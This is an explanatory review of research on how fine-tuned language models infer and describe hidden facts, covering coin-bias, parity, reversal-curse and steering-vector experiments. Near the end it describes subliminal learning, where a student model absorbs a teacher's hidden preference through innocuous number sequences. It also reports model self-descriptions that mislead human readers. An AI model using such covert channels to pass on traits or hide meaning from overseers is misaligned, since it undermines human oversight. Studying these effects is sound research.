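The team then tested the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models on distances to cities that were not in the training data. For cities at least 2,000 km away, the typical error was 283 km. A model could get about as close by recalling the distance to a city near the new one, so this result does not show that the models had located the hidden cities.

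The city names are better evidence. When the team asked which city an ID stood for without offering options, the models gave the right name in an average of 56% of valid answers, which exclude refusals. With five IDs, the shuffled-codename baseline can average at most 20%.

In a multiple-choice question whose options are France and the countries closest to it, a model can pick France without any fine-tuning because France is in the middle. To avoid this, the team offered France along with other countries close to Belgium. The models could pick the right country from these lists, and the right city from a list of cities in one country, such as Paris from a list with Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Nice.

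The city a model names doesn't always fit the distances it predicts. The models did worse on cities less than 2,000 km from the hidden one, probably because they had trouble producing distances shorter than those in training. A model may identify City 50337 as Paris but greatly overestimate its distance to Brussels, even though it learned in pretraining that Paris and Brussels are less than 300 km apart.

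GPT-3.5 could already describe Paris before this fine-tuning, so it only had to link an ID to that city. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied places that were new to the model. Park trained small transformers, the type of network that most language models use, on seven kinds of geometric questions about 5,075 real cities. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned a model on one kind of question about them at a time, mixed with some of the original data. After fine-tuning on distances, the model could answer only distance questions about the new cities, although their distances to known cities determine their locations. After fine-tuning on angles, it could answer other kinds of questions about them too.

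A model can therefore learn to predict distances to a place without being able to use its location for anything else. GPT-3.5 may have avoided this problem because the hidden cities were already familiar to it, which would fit the suggestion that fine-tuning only connects a codename to an existing concept. But the difference could also arise because Park's models were far smaller and were never trained on ordinary language, or because GPT-3.5 was trained on compass directions as well as distances.

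Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, found that a small language model can build a map of unfamiliar places. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on distances and directions between 1,024 invented places on a square map 100 km across. The model could predict distances between pairs it had not seen with an average error of about 0.1%. A second, much smaller network estimated the places' coordinates from the model's internal activations with an average error of about 1.2 km. The model did not write these coordinates itself, so the result doesn't show that it could describe the map it had encoded.

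Wang and colleagues also repeated the Locations task on Gemma 3 12B. As with functions, the model had almost no success when they trained additions to all its layers, but some success when they trained an addition to a single middle layer.

### Coins

In this task, each document records one flip of one coin. A typical program prints the result of KLS.flip(), which is H or T, where KLS is the coin's codename. There are 15 kinds of program, including one that prints whether a bet on the coin succeeded. Each fine-tune has four coins. Two are fair, one favors heads, and one favors tails by the same amount. The favored side comes up 70% of the time in half of the fine-tunes and 80% in the other half.

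Unlike a single number pair, which rules out most functions, a single coin flip is consistent with a bias of either 0.7 or 0.8. A model has to combine many flips to tell the two biases apart, and the team calculated how many.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 0.7 or a 0.8 chance of heads. Someone flips it n times, counts the heads H, and answers 0.8 if H is at least some threshold τ and 0.7 otherwise. The chance of a wrong answer is

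½ · P(H ≥ τ | 0.7) + ½ · P(H < τ | 0.8).

The team found that 122 is the smallest number of flips, n, at which the best threshold brings the error below 10%. Over that many flips, a 0.7 coin gives 85.4 heads on average and a 0.8 coin gives 97.6. The standard deviation, √(np(1 − p)), is about 5.1 for the first coin and 4.4 for the second. A threshold of 92 heads is therefore about 1.3 standard deviations from both averages, and a bell curve has about 10% of its area beyond that point on one side. Bringing the error below 5% takes 200 flips.

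If the flips are independent, no way of using them does better than the best threshold, so a model that is right 90% of the time must have used at least 122 flips. Those 122 flips may come from both coins, because each fine-tune has one coin biased towards heads and one biased equally towards tails. The training set had 1,500 flips for each coin.

The team described 100 flips of a coin and asked the models whether 70 or 80 heads was more likely. Every model preferred 80, including the half trained on coins with a 0.7 bias, for which 70 was the right answer. This may be because the models tended to learn exaggerated biases from the flips they were trained on.

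The strength of the preference was more informative, because models trained on the 0.8 bias gave the answer "80" a higher probability than models trained on the 0.7 bias did. From these probabilities, the team could correctly classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Guessing would almost never do as well, even if the team chose the cutoff after seeing the results.

This shows that the models had combined many flips, but not that they could state the bias. To interpret the probabilities, the team needed to compare models of both kinds. If they had only one model and it gave "80" a probability of 0.65, they would not know whether that was a strong or weak preference.

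In the free-form version, the model writes Python code for the coin, including its probability of heads. An answer within 0.1 of the true value counts as correct, so 0.75 would be correct for both a 0.7 coin and a 0.8 coin. Even with this margin, scores were low, though above the baseline.

The models did better on coarser questions. GPT-3.5 could usually tell which side a biased coin favored, but it could not tell biased coins from fair ones. These answers are inconsistent, since a coin that favors heads is biased. GPT-4 did very well on both questions.

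### Parity Learning

The latent here consists of the values of eight variables, four of which are 1 and four 0. Each variable has a random name of five capital letters. Each training document is a short Python program that adds four, five or six of the variables and prints the sum modulo 2, also called its parity, which is 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd.

A version with three variables shows how such sums can determine the values:

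X1 + X2 + X3 = 1
X2 + X3 = 0
X1 + X2 = 1 (all modulo 2)

None of these equations alone gives the value of a variable. Subtracting the second from the first leaves X1 = 1. The third equation then gives X2 = 0, and the second gives X3 = 0.

Sums of an even number of variables could never determine the bits on their own. Flipping every bit raises or lowers each variable by one, so a sum of an even number of variables keeps its parity. The second and third equations, which have two variables each, therefore hold for both (1, 0, 0) and the flipped values (0, 1, 1). Only the first equation, which has three variables, rules out the flipped values, because 0 + 1 + 1 is even.

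In the real task, sums of four or six variables can at most show which variables are equal. The model needs the sums of five to find out which group is 1 and which is 0. Knowing that there are four of each would not help, since that stays true if every 0 and 1 is swapped.

These equations are easy to solve on paper, but parity is known to be hard for systems that learn from examples. One reason is that a model gets little benefit from learning the values one at a time. If it knows four of the five variables in a sum, it can still only guess at the answer.

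The task is easier than it looks, however, because the team drew the variables with replacement, so the same one can appear several times in a sum. Two copies of a variable add up to an even number, so they cancel. In the sum A + B + B + A + C, for example, only C is left, so the printed output is the value of C. Of the 8⁵ = 32,768 equally likely ways to draw five variables, 5,888 (18%) reduce to a single variable. About a third of the 32,000 documents have five variables, so roughly 1,900 documents, or 240 for each variable, reveal the value of one variable. The model still has to account for the cancellation, but it doesn't have to combine documents to find the bits.

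The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave the correct value an average probability of 80%, whether the team asked in plain English or with a Python print statement. A model that always answered 0 or 1 but ignored the variable's name would average 50%. An average of 80% is what a model would get if it had fully learned roughly 60% of the values and guessed the rest.

The Python question is also close to the training task. A program that prints one variable is much like a program that prints the parity of one variable, and both output a single bit. Answering it is therefore closer to training than writing "x + 14" after seeing only numbers. The plain-English question is further from the training task, but it still follows a line of Python that imports the variable.

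The 80% figure also bears on whether the models predict sums from the values they state. If a model added five values, each right 80% of the time with independent errors, it would get the parity right only when the number of errors was even, which happens (1 + 0.6⁵)/2 = 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. If the models do much better than this, as their general record on training tasks suggests, they probably predict most sums in some other way.

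For instance, they could remember the answers. If the order of the variables doesn't matter, there are only 2,838 different sums of four, five or six variables, and each appears about 11 times on average. The errors also might not be independent. A model that had flipped every bit would state all eight values wrongly but still predict every sum of four or six variables correctly.

### Mixture of Functions

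In the other tasks, every latent has a codename, which gives the model something to attach the latent to and signals that there is something to learn. Real training data would often lack such labels, so the team designed a task without them.

For each fine-tune, the team picked two functions from a list of five: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, ⌊x/2⌋ and x mod 2. Each document begins with a vague instruction, such as "Map the input to the output", followed by three inputs and their outputs. All three pairs in a document use the same function, which the team chose at random from the two. If the functions are x − 1 and 3x, one document might map 76 to 75, 45 to 44 and −19 to −20, while another maps −26 to −78. No document names a function or indicates that there are two.

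The model has to predict all three outputs. For the second and third, it can work out the function from the pairs already in the document. For the first, it has only the input, so the best it can do is give each of the two possible outputs (75 and 228 if the input is 76) a probability of one half. The GPT-3.5 models learned to do this almost perfectly.

To ask about the latent, the team showed the model a document with the outputs blanked out, followed by a list of all five functions. The model had to select every function that could have been used. An answer counted as correct only if it contained both right functions and no others. There are ten possible pairs, so a model that guessed a pair without using its fine-tuning would score 10% on average.

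GPT-3.5 scored poorly but above the baseline. It also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were, and when asked for the largest or smallest output a given input could have.

These results show that a model can report something about a latent that has no codename, although the test gave it a lot of help. The question made clear that there was a choice of functions and listed the candidates, so the model didn't have to work out either of these things itself. The blanked-out document may also have acted as a kind of codename. The team thinks the model probably tied what it had learned to the prompt format, and they found that including this document improved the answers. A commenter on *Connecting the Dots* suggested that fine-tuning could connect the two functions to any prompt that consists of a number.

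### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

The team ran all four tasks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the same training data and settings. GPT-4 had the higher average score on the test questions in every task.

GPT-4 may have scored higher in Locations partly because it had learned the training task better. Its typical error in predicted distances was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. In the other three tasks, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at the training task but still did better on the questions, so its advantage there must have had another cause.

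GPT-4's higher averages do not necessarily mean that it is better at stating what it has learned. The averages cover every question in a task, including those that ask the model to use the latent without stating it. In Coins, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at giving the size of a bias, and its higher average came from questions about which side a coin favored and whether it was biased. The team thinks that better general reasoning explains part of this difference. A model can also lose points for reasons unrelated to the latent. In Parity Learning, GPT-3.5 often gave answers of the wrong type, such as a number instead of True or False, though the team corrected for this in its overall comparison.

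The comparison is also weak evidence that the ability grows with model size. It covers only two models, and OpenAI has not disclosed how their architectures or fine-tuning methods differ. The team chose the settings and task difficulty using GPT-3.5 alone, which if anything should have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, but the result could still come from better pretraining data or a different fine-tuning method. One researcher said in the discussion of *Connecting the Dots* that they could not draw firm conclusions about scale.

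The only comparison within one family of models used two versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. The team fine-tuned both on Parity Learning, using 12 times as many training examples as for the GPT models, and both beat the baseline. The 8-billion-parameter version was better at stating the values of the variables, while the 70-billion-parameter version was better at using them inside other programs.

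## Inverting, combining and drawing consequences from what was learned

A model could define a function correctly after learning only that the text "x − 1" goes with its codename. If it has instead learned how inputs relate to outputs, it should also be able to use that relation in ways the fine-tuning never required, such as working back from an output to an input. *Connecting the Dots* includes several tests of this kind.

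### Working backwards

In the inversion test, the model must find a number n for which a function returns −76. If the function is x − 1, the answer is −75. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models could do this even though every program they saw during fine-tuning supplied the inputs and left them to predict the output.

Inversion is easier for some functions because any input that gives the stated output counts as correct. If the function is x, −x, x mod 2, x mod 3 or max(x, −2), a model can apply it to the output and always get a valid answer. For the two functions that return True or False, a large share of integers are correct. The other 12 of the 19 functions are real tests of inversion.

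The functions with large constants are a stricter test, since each output has only one correct input. The models could invert even x + 883, where f(n) = 100 means n = −783. Searching a memorized list of pairs would often fail, because the plain pairs covered less than half of the possible inputs.

Another test gives the model a definition, such as x + 5, and asks which codename it belongs to. The models could do this too, but the question lists five codenames. A model can recall what each one does and compare it with the definition, which still means going from codename to definition, as in a reflection question. The Locations task has the same weakness when it asks which of five city IDs is in France.

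### Combining what was learned

The team also tested whether the models could add or subtract the outputs of two functions, or feed the output of one into another. The models had practiced this during fine-tuning, but only with the eight augmented functions. The test used nine of the eleven functions that had appeared only in plain pairs, leaving out the two that return True or False.

The models beat the baseline by 20% on addition and subtraction but by only 6% on composition. The baseline is how often the models' answers match the correct outputs for other inputs. The team described the ability as weak but statistically significant.

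Unfamiliar numbers probably don't explain why composition was so hard. The team kept the inputs between −15 and 14, so any integer the first function returns is between −45 and 45. The models had therefore seen each step of such a calculation about 13 times in training. Only the two functions that multiply by a fraction could produce an unfamiliar input for the second step, such as 4.5.

A likelier reason is that the steps of a composition have to happen in order. A model can work out two outputs at the same time before adding them, but to compose two functions it needs the first function's output before it can apply the second, and it has to finish both steps without writing anything down. Composition was also one of the few tests on which an ordinary GPT-3.5 model, with number pairs in its prompt, did better than the fine-tuned models.

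In the Locations task, the team asked which food people commonly eat in a hidden city, identified only by an ID. For Paris, the options might be boeuf bourguignon and dishes from Britain, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Germany. To answer, the model has to link the ID to France and France to the dish. The team used only foods whose country GPT-3.5 could already identify, so a wrong answer would usually mean the model had not linked the ID to the right country or could not take both steps at once.

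The models gave the correct food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random choice among five options. The same correction for lucky guesses as before implies that a model knew the answer in about 46% of cases.

The food question needs only one new fact, the identity of the city, and the model learned everything else in pretraining. Composition needs two new functions. This may be why the food results look stronger, although the tasks differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. The model also may not take two separate steps. Fine-tuning could connect the ID to Paris and French things in general, which would let the model get from the ID to the dish in one step.

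One test in the Coins task makes the model act on what it learned by betting either 25 or 75 on heads, and it wins or loses that amount. It should bet 75 if the coin favors heads and 25 if it favors tails. GPT-3.5 did better than chance, so it could use the direction of a coin's bias to make a decision even though it was poor at stating how large the bias was.

### The Reversal Curse

The inversion results are surprising because models often fail to reverse facts they learned in training. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the Reversal Curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". For example, a model trained on their invented fact that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey through Time" may complete that sentence correctly when given her name, but fail to name her when asked who directed the film.

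"A is B" is only shorthand, and swapping its two sides can make a true statement false, as when "every cat is an animal" becomes "every animal is a cat." *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the problem using a relation R and its inverse R⁻¹. After learning that A stands in relation R to B, the model should be able to produce A when given B and R⁻¹. For the function x − 1, the inverse is x + 1.

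Treutlein and colleagues suggest two reasons why the curse might not apply to their functions. One is that a simple function is not an arbitrary link between two unfamiliar names. The other is that the model already learned how to invert functions in pretraining. They did not test either hypothesis.

In later work on the reversal curse, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*) trained small models from scratch on 20,000 facts linking 1,000 made-up entities. Nearly all of these facts appeared in both directions, so the models had ample evidence of how each relation reverses. The training data gave 200 facts only in the forward direction. Models trained in the usual way, by predicting the next token, scored close to 0% when asked for the reverse of those 200. A pretrained model, Gemma 3 4B, also scored close to 0% on three other sets of facts, including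 the invented celebrities.

Two other training methods did better. One hides random words and trains the model to fill them in from the text on both sides. The other keeps next-token prediction but puts a partly blanked-out copy of each sentence before the full one. If the copy includes B but not the name A, the model has to predict A after seeing B.

On the invented celebrities, an older model, BERT-Large, reached 86% accuracy with the first method, and Gemma 3 4B reached 45% with the second. But when Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid A, so that the model never had to predict A from B, accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets of facts where they tried this. Adding reversed sentences to the training data can also work, and researchers have used this to help models report the triggers of learned behaviors.

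Even the models that could answer in both directions appear to have stored each direction separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal activations for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart. They also looked for a consistent step from one to the other, but a simple classifier often could not distinguish this step from the step between two different facts. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link remains possible.

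These results suggest that the two reasons depend on each other, because knowing how to reverse a relation helps only when the relation follows a rule. The models trained from scratch had thousands of examples of reversal, but these did not help them reverse a new fact, because nobody can calculate an arbitrary name from the other half of the fact. For the function x − 1, a model that knows how to invert functions can calculate the input by adding 1 to the output.

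GPT-3.5's training in the function experiment also suggests that it calculated the inputs. During training, it never had to predict an input from an output. In experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues, a model under the equivalent restriction could not retrieve any facts in reverse. GPT-3.5 could still find inputs, so it was probably not looking up memorized pairs backwards.

A direct test would replace the simple function with a random shuffle of the integers from −99 to 98, so that the model could predict outputs only by memorizing them. If it predicted outputs well but could not find the input for a given output, inversion would depend on the function having a simple rule. Treutlein and colleagues did not run this experiment.

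### Equality, order and inclusion

Equality, "less than" and "is a subset of" are useful for testing whether a model has learned a relation, because their logical properties determine exactly which new statements follow from the training data. The preprint *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) uses all three and describes an unusual training method that changes almost nothing in the model.

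A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. The team added new tokens to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, gave them random embeddings, and trained only those embeddings. The new tokens work like codenames. Because the original weights stayed fixed, whatever the model knows about "less than" must come from pretraining.

The training documents are yes-or-no questions, such as whether v₁ < v₂, and some ask instead whether the statement is wrong. In the simplest version, the model learns only that each token is less than the next one. The test then covers three properties:

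- Irreflexivity: no token is less than itself.
- Asymmetry: if v₁ < v₂, then v₂ < v₁ is false.
- Transitivity: if v₁ < v₂ and v₂ < v₃, then v₁ < v₃.

Llama scored between 97% and 99% on transitivity in this version, but only 1% on asymmetry and 9% on irreflexivity. All the statements in the training data were true, and the model had evidently learned to accept almost everything, so its high score on transitivity is not evidence of reasoning.

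The results became more informative when the team then added statements about the properties they were not testing, including false ones. For transitivity, Llama's accuracy was 61% for tokens two places apart and 90% for tokens nine places apart. If the model worked through the chain one step at a time, accuracy should fall as the chain gets longer, because each step is another chance to make a mistake.

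The rise makes more sense if training places the tokens along a scale, as if they were numbers. Small errors in position could then swap two neighbors but would rarely swap two tokens at opposite ends. When the team plotted the trained embeddings, they were arranged similarly to the model's ordinary number tokens. This supports the team's view that most of the reasoning happens in training, when the tokens get their positions. However, the pattern was visible only when they averaged the embeddings from ten runs, not in any single run.

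On asymmetry, Llama was right 97% of the time for tokens nine places apart but only 12% of the time for neighbors. Errors in position alone should give about 50% for neighbors, so the model also tended to accept statements, probably because only about 18% of those in its training data were false. A model can thus learn that v₁ < v₂ and still usually accept that v₂ < v₁.

The results for equality bear on the Reversal Curse. After learning v₁ = v₂ and similar statements, Llama was right about the reversed versions 75% of the time, and Mistral 65%. Shaki and colleagues conclude that these models can learn symmetry and that the curse is a problem of language, since "is" can mean equality, as in "A is B", or just describe something, as in "the sky is blue".

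This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of Coda-Forno and colleagues. Their models trained from scratch never saw the word "is". Each relation and its inverse had separate tokens, and the models still failed. The symmetry results are also fragile. With the extra statements in training, Mistral scored between 40% and 49%, no better than guessing.

Shaki and colleagues also make a stronger criticism. Tests of the curse usually ask a model to produce A when given B, whereas their test shows both names and asks whether the statement is true. A model might fail to produce Daphne Barrington's name but still accept that she directed the film, so the failure is weak evidence that it would reject the reversed statement. Similarly, choosing the correct codename from a list is weak evidence that a model could produce it without the list.

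The published version reports that models mostly beat chance across the three relations but do not answer every query consistently. One can often recover the right answer by asking in several ways instead of relying on a single reflection question.

### True and false conclusions from the same mechanism

A model can also learn a connection that was only a coincidence in its training data. Huang and colleagues argue that models draw true and false conclusions from new facts in the same way. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about people with invented names.

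One dataset gave the city each person lived in and, for 20% of the people, the language they spoke. Everyone in Paris spoke French. The test was whether the model would infer the language of the remaining 80%. Other datasets had the same structure but used made-up connections, such as one between a person's sport and favorite kind of music.

Each dataset had five possible facts and five possible conclusions. The team ranked all ten by the probability the model gave them and recorded the position of the answer that fit the pattern, counting from 0.

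| Connection | Average rank across the five models |
|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 to 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 to 3.63 |
| Profession and color | 0.82 to 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 to 1.28 |

A model that ranked the ten answers at random would average 4.5. But a model that had learned only the type of answer, such as a color, and ranked the five answers of that type first in random order would average 2. By that standard, 17 of the 20 results for made-up connections show some learning, though a few only barely. The models clearly did better on real connections, probably because they had already learned them in pretraining.

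Huang and colleagues call conclusions drawn from made-up connections hallucinations. The term can mislead, because these conclusions fit the training data perfectly. If every tennis player in the data likes jazz, it is reasonable to guess that the next one does too. The guess becomes a mistake when the model applies it to people outside the data, where the pattern doesn't hold.

To explain why models learn such connections from so few examples, the team analyzed a very small transformer with a single attention layer. It receives a person s and a relation r, such as "speaks", and gives each possible answer a a score. If the model always pays equal attention to s and r, the score is

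score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r).

W is a table of numbers with a row for each answer and a column for each person and each relation. Each entry measures how strongly that person or relation counts toward that answer.

In a transformer, W is the product of an output matrix and a value matrix, W = W_O W_Vᵀ, and training adjusts the two separately. Theorists often merge them to simplify the analysis. This seems harmless because the merged matrix can represent the same tables if the separate matrices are large enough.

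The two versions nevertheless generalized differently. The team trained both on 80 people and 20 pairs of a fact and a conclusion. Four people shared each pair, and the data gave the conclusion for only one of them. Both versions fit the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices also inferred the conclusions for the other three.

Many tables fit the data, and the difference comes from which one gradient descent, the standard training procedure, produces. Once every training answer is correct, increasing the weights can still lower the loss, so they keep growing while their proportions settle. The resulting table is, up to scale, the smallest one that scores each correct training answer at least 1 higher than every other answer.

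What counts as smallest depends on the version. For the merged matrix, it is the table with the lowest sum of squared entries. For separate matrices, training keeps the squared entries of W_O and W_V small instead. This amounts to minimizing the nuclear norm of W, written ‖W‖₊ here:

‖W‖₊ = min ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²), over all W_O and W_V with W_O W_Vᵀ = W.

Here ‖W_O‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W_O, and likewise for W_V. The nuclear norm is also the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the strength of the independent patterns in the table. It tends to be lower when columns share a pattern, so minimizing it favors treating similar people alike.

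### A worked example

Suppose five people live in Paris and five in Tokyo. The training data give everyone's city but only one person's language in each city. Alice lives in Paris and speaks French. Raul also lives in Paris, but the data don't mention his language. Putting these numbers into the formula of Huang and colleagues for separate matrices gives the following entries:

| Answer | Alice | Raul | "lives in" | "speaks" |
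|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Tokyo | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| French | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Japanese | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

Adding Raul's column to the "speaks" column gives French a score of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, Japanese 1/4, Paris 0 and Tokyo −1. The model correctly answers that Raul speaks French, though by a smaller margin than for Alice, whose scores for French and Japanese are 1 and 0.

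Setting the language entries to 0 for Raul and the seven other people whose language is missing gives a table that still fits the training data, but French and Japanese now tie for Raul. The sum of squared entries falls from 9 to 8, so the merged version favors the new table. The nuclear norm rises from about 4.41 to 4.58, so the version with separate matrices favors the original table, in which Raul's column is more like Alice's.

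Between French and Japanese, the correct answer leads by at least √(m₁/m₂) or 1, whichever is smaller, where m₁ is the number of people in each city whose language is known and m₂ is the number whose language is missing. Here that minimum is √(1/4) = 1/2. In this model, a single example per city is enough for the correct answer to lead, and even with 100 missing languages for each known one, the lead would be at least 0.1.

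The calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean. If Alice coded in Java and the person in Tokyo coded in Python, the numbers would be the same, and the model would infer that Raul codes in Java.

The proof covers much less than a real language model. It assumes fixed attention for the version with separate matrices, and it shows only that training heads towards a table that meets the conditions for a minimum. The team conjectures that training reaches the minimum itself. The results on the five larger models fit the theory, but they don't show that those models use the same mechanism.

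The small model also reaches the right answer without learning the rule that people in Paris speak French. It goes directly from Raul to French. It could not state the rule even if it could write sentences, because Paris appeared in its training only as an answer, never in a question.

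## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

A fine-tuned model that states a function it has seen only in examples may have worked the function out either during fine-tuning or while answering the question. In the first case, fine-tuning stored a representation of the function, and the model only has to put it into words. In the second, fine-tuning stored only separate number pairs, and the model works out the rule from them when asked, so nobody would find the function by looking in the weights.

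### During training or when the question comes

The main behavioral evidence comes from *Connecting the Dots*, which compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on all five tasks. With up to 200 relevant documents in its prompt and no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task than it did after fine-tuning. In Locations, Coins and Parity Learning, it did essentially no better than the baseline. In Mixture of Functions, it beat the baseline on most questions, but its scores fell as the number of documents rose.

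With 200 documents in its context, GPT-3.5 had enough information to infer the latent. Two hundred flips can distinguish a coin with bias 0.7 from one with bias 0.8 with 95% accuracy, a few distances and directions are enough to locate a city, and finding eight bits takes far fewer than 200 sums. The model evidently could not extract the latent from the documents in one pass through the network. This supports the earlier conclusion about functions, that models probably infer the latent during fine-tuning rather than from memorized documents when they are asked about it.

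This argument depends on how weak GPT-3.5 was at learning from its prompt. With documents in the prompt, the newer GPT-4o did better on the hidden cities, although it still fell short of fine-tuning. The amounts of data also differed, since a fine-tuned model had seen up to 32,000 relevant documents. Park also cites studies in which fine-tuning consistently did worse than in-context learning at integrating new knowledge.

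A result from Atkinson and colleagues complicates the choice between the two times. They tested successive checkpoints of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as it learned to make choices for fictitious characters. When the model had to answer at once, the match between the preferences it reported and those it had learned collapsed early in training and recovered only later. When it could reason in writing first, the match stayed comparatively high throughout, although it had never been trained on such reasoning. The early checkpoints may therefore have held information that the model could not use when answering immediately. This was a single run, but it suggests that where a model stores what it has learned matters as well as when it learns it.

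### What an adapter can add

Wang and colleagues looked for the stored information in Gemma 3 12B. A model of this kind represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and each layer in its stack adds to these numbers. Within a layer, the attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP block works on each token separately.

The team fine-tuned the model with a LoRA adapter (the name stands for "low-rank adaptation"). Suppose part of a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. The adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the output becomes

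Wx + (α/r)BAx.

Training adjusts only A and B. The rank r is the number of rows in A and the number of columns in B, and α is a fixed scale. If the rows of A are a₁, …, aᵣ and the columns of B are b₁, …, bᵣ, then

BAx = (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (aᵣ·x)bᵣ.

Each b is a fixed direction, and each a·x is a single number that depends on the input. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses this form to describe an adapter as a set of steering vectors whose strength varies with the input. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behavior, for example towards refusing requests.

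A rank-1 adapter can add only multiples of a single vector, b. Wang and colleagues used rank 64, which lets an adapter add very different vectors at different tokens.

### One direction for every token

The team trained separate adapters, each on the MLP block of a single layer. The best layer was 2 for the function 3x + 2, 15 for the city of Tokyo, and 22 for a task about risk. In the risk task, the model learned to always choose the risky option or always the safe one, and then had to describe its attitude to risk.

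They then ran the model with and without the adapter and subtracted the MLP block's output without it from the output with it, to get the vector the adapter adds at each token. They recorded these vectors for the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. This gave 40 vectors, which form 780 pairs to compare.

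The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. Random vectors with thousands of entries almost always score close to 0. Nearly all the pairs had a cosine similarity with an absolute value close to 1. The adapter could have used 64 directions but used essentially one, even on a passage about naval warfare.

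Because absolute values treat opposite directions as equal, this result shows only that the additions share a line. Their length and sign could still change from token to token. To test whether a constant vector would be enough, the team extracted the shared direction from the adapter in two ways. They either took the first principal component of 20 of the added vectors, which is the direction in which they vary most, or scaled the 20 vectors to length 1 and averaged them. They set the length of the result to match the adapter's average addition in that direction. They then removed the adapter and added this same vector to the original model for every input.

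The model could now describe the function 3x + 2. When applied in early layers, the vector scored close to the adapter, but its results varied more between runs and were worse overall. The adapter therefore gets much of its effect by adding the same vector everywhere. Some of the gap between the two may come from the adapter's ability to vary the strength of what it adds.

One constant vector would not be enough for the original experiment, in which GPT-3.5 learned 19 functions at once, because adding the same vector for every codename does little to tell the functions apart. If this account applies to GPT-3.5, fine-tuning must have taught it to add a different vector for each codename.

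### Vectors trained directly

Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors without an adapter. They added a random vector of length 1 to the output of one MLP block and trained only that vector. They added it only at the codename's tokens for functions and cities, and only at the last token before the answer for the risk task. On all three tasks, the best of these vectors did as well as the adapters or better, though for Tokyo the vectors worked only in layers 14 to 16.

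Training changed only the few thousand numbers in the vector and left the rest of the network unchanged. The original weights must therefore do the arithmetic when the model predicts f(50) and produce "3 * n + 2" when someone asks for a definition. The vector only determines which function they apply and describe.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to the smaller Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding, the vector that represents the word where text enters the model. Each training question ended with a request for the kind of answer the word named, and the example answers all shared that trait, such as being short, flattering or wrong. The team then asked the model what the word meant.

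To check the model's description of an invented word, researchers put the description in the prompt in place of the word and measured the effect. Across seven concepts, the invented words moved the model's answers an average of 92% of the way from its usual behavior to that of the training examples, while the model's own longer descriptions moved them 83% of the way. The gap was much larger for a word that made the model use "like" more often, where the word moved the answers 103% of the way and the description 32%.

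A description can also affect the model's behavior while misleading a human reader. Gemma described a word that stood for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". This doesn't mention being wrong, yet the model's descriptions of this concept had a stronger effect than the word itself. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for synonyms of a word that stood for one-sentence answers, the model offered "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the replies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

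A vector's position in the text may affect how widely it acts. In an experiment reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers took fine-tuned models and restored the original model's activations at chosen tokens, one layer at a time. Learned behaviors that appeared only in a narrow range of contexts depended more on the tokens of the opening instructions, while those that appeared widely depended more on the tokens that open every reply. The positions Wang and colleagues chose fit this pattern, since a codename appears only in questions about one function or city, while an attitude to risk could affect any answer.

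### A concept that already exists

Wang and colleagues propose what they call a fuzzy hypothesis, that the original model already represents the latent and its internal circuits use that representation for many tasks. Under this hypothesis, fine-tuning finds a vector that moves the activations towards that representation. For example, the concept of Tokyo already affects what the model writes about distances, countries and food. If fine-tuning on distances finds a vector that activates this concept, the model's answers about countries and food would improve too. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, training builds a new association between a person and an answer.

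If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning should fail to teach a concept that the model cannot already activate. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this in a related case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned on those numbers a "student", which was a copy of the same model without the instruction. The student often came to prefer the same animal, although the numbers did not mention it.

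Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the instruction shifted the teacher's. Adding the student's shift to the original model reproduced much of the preference. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the preference.

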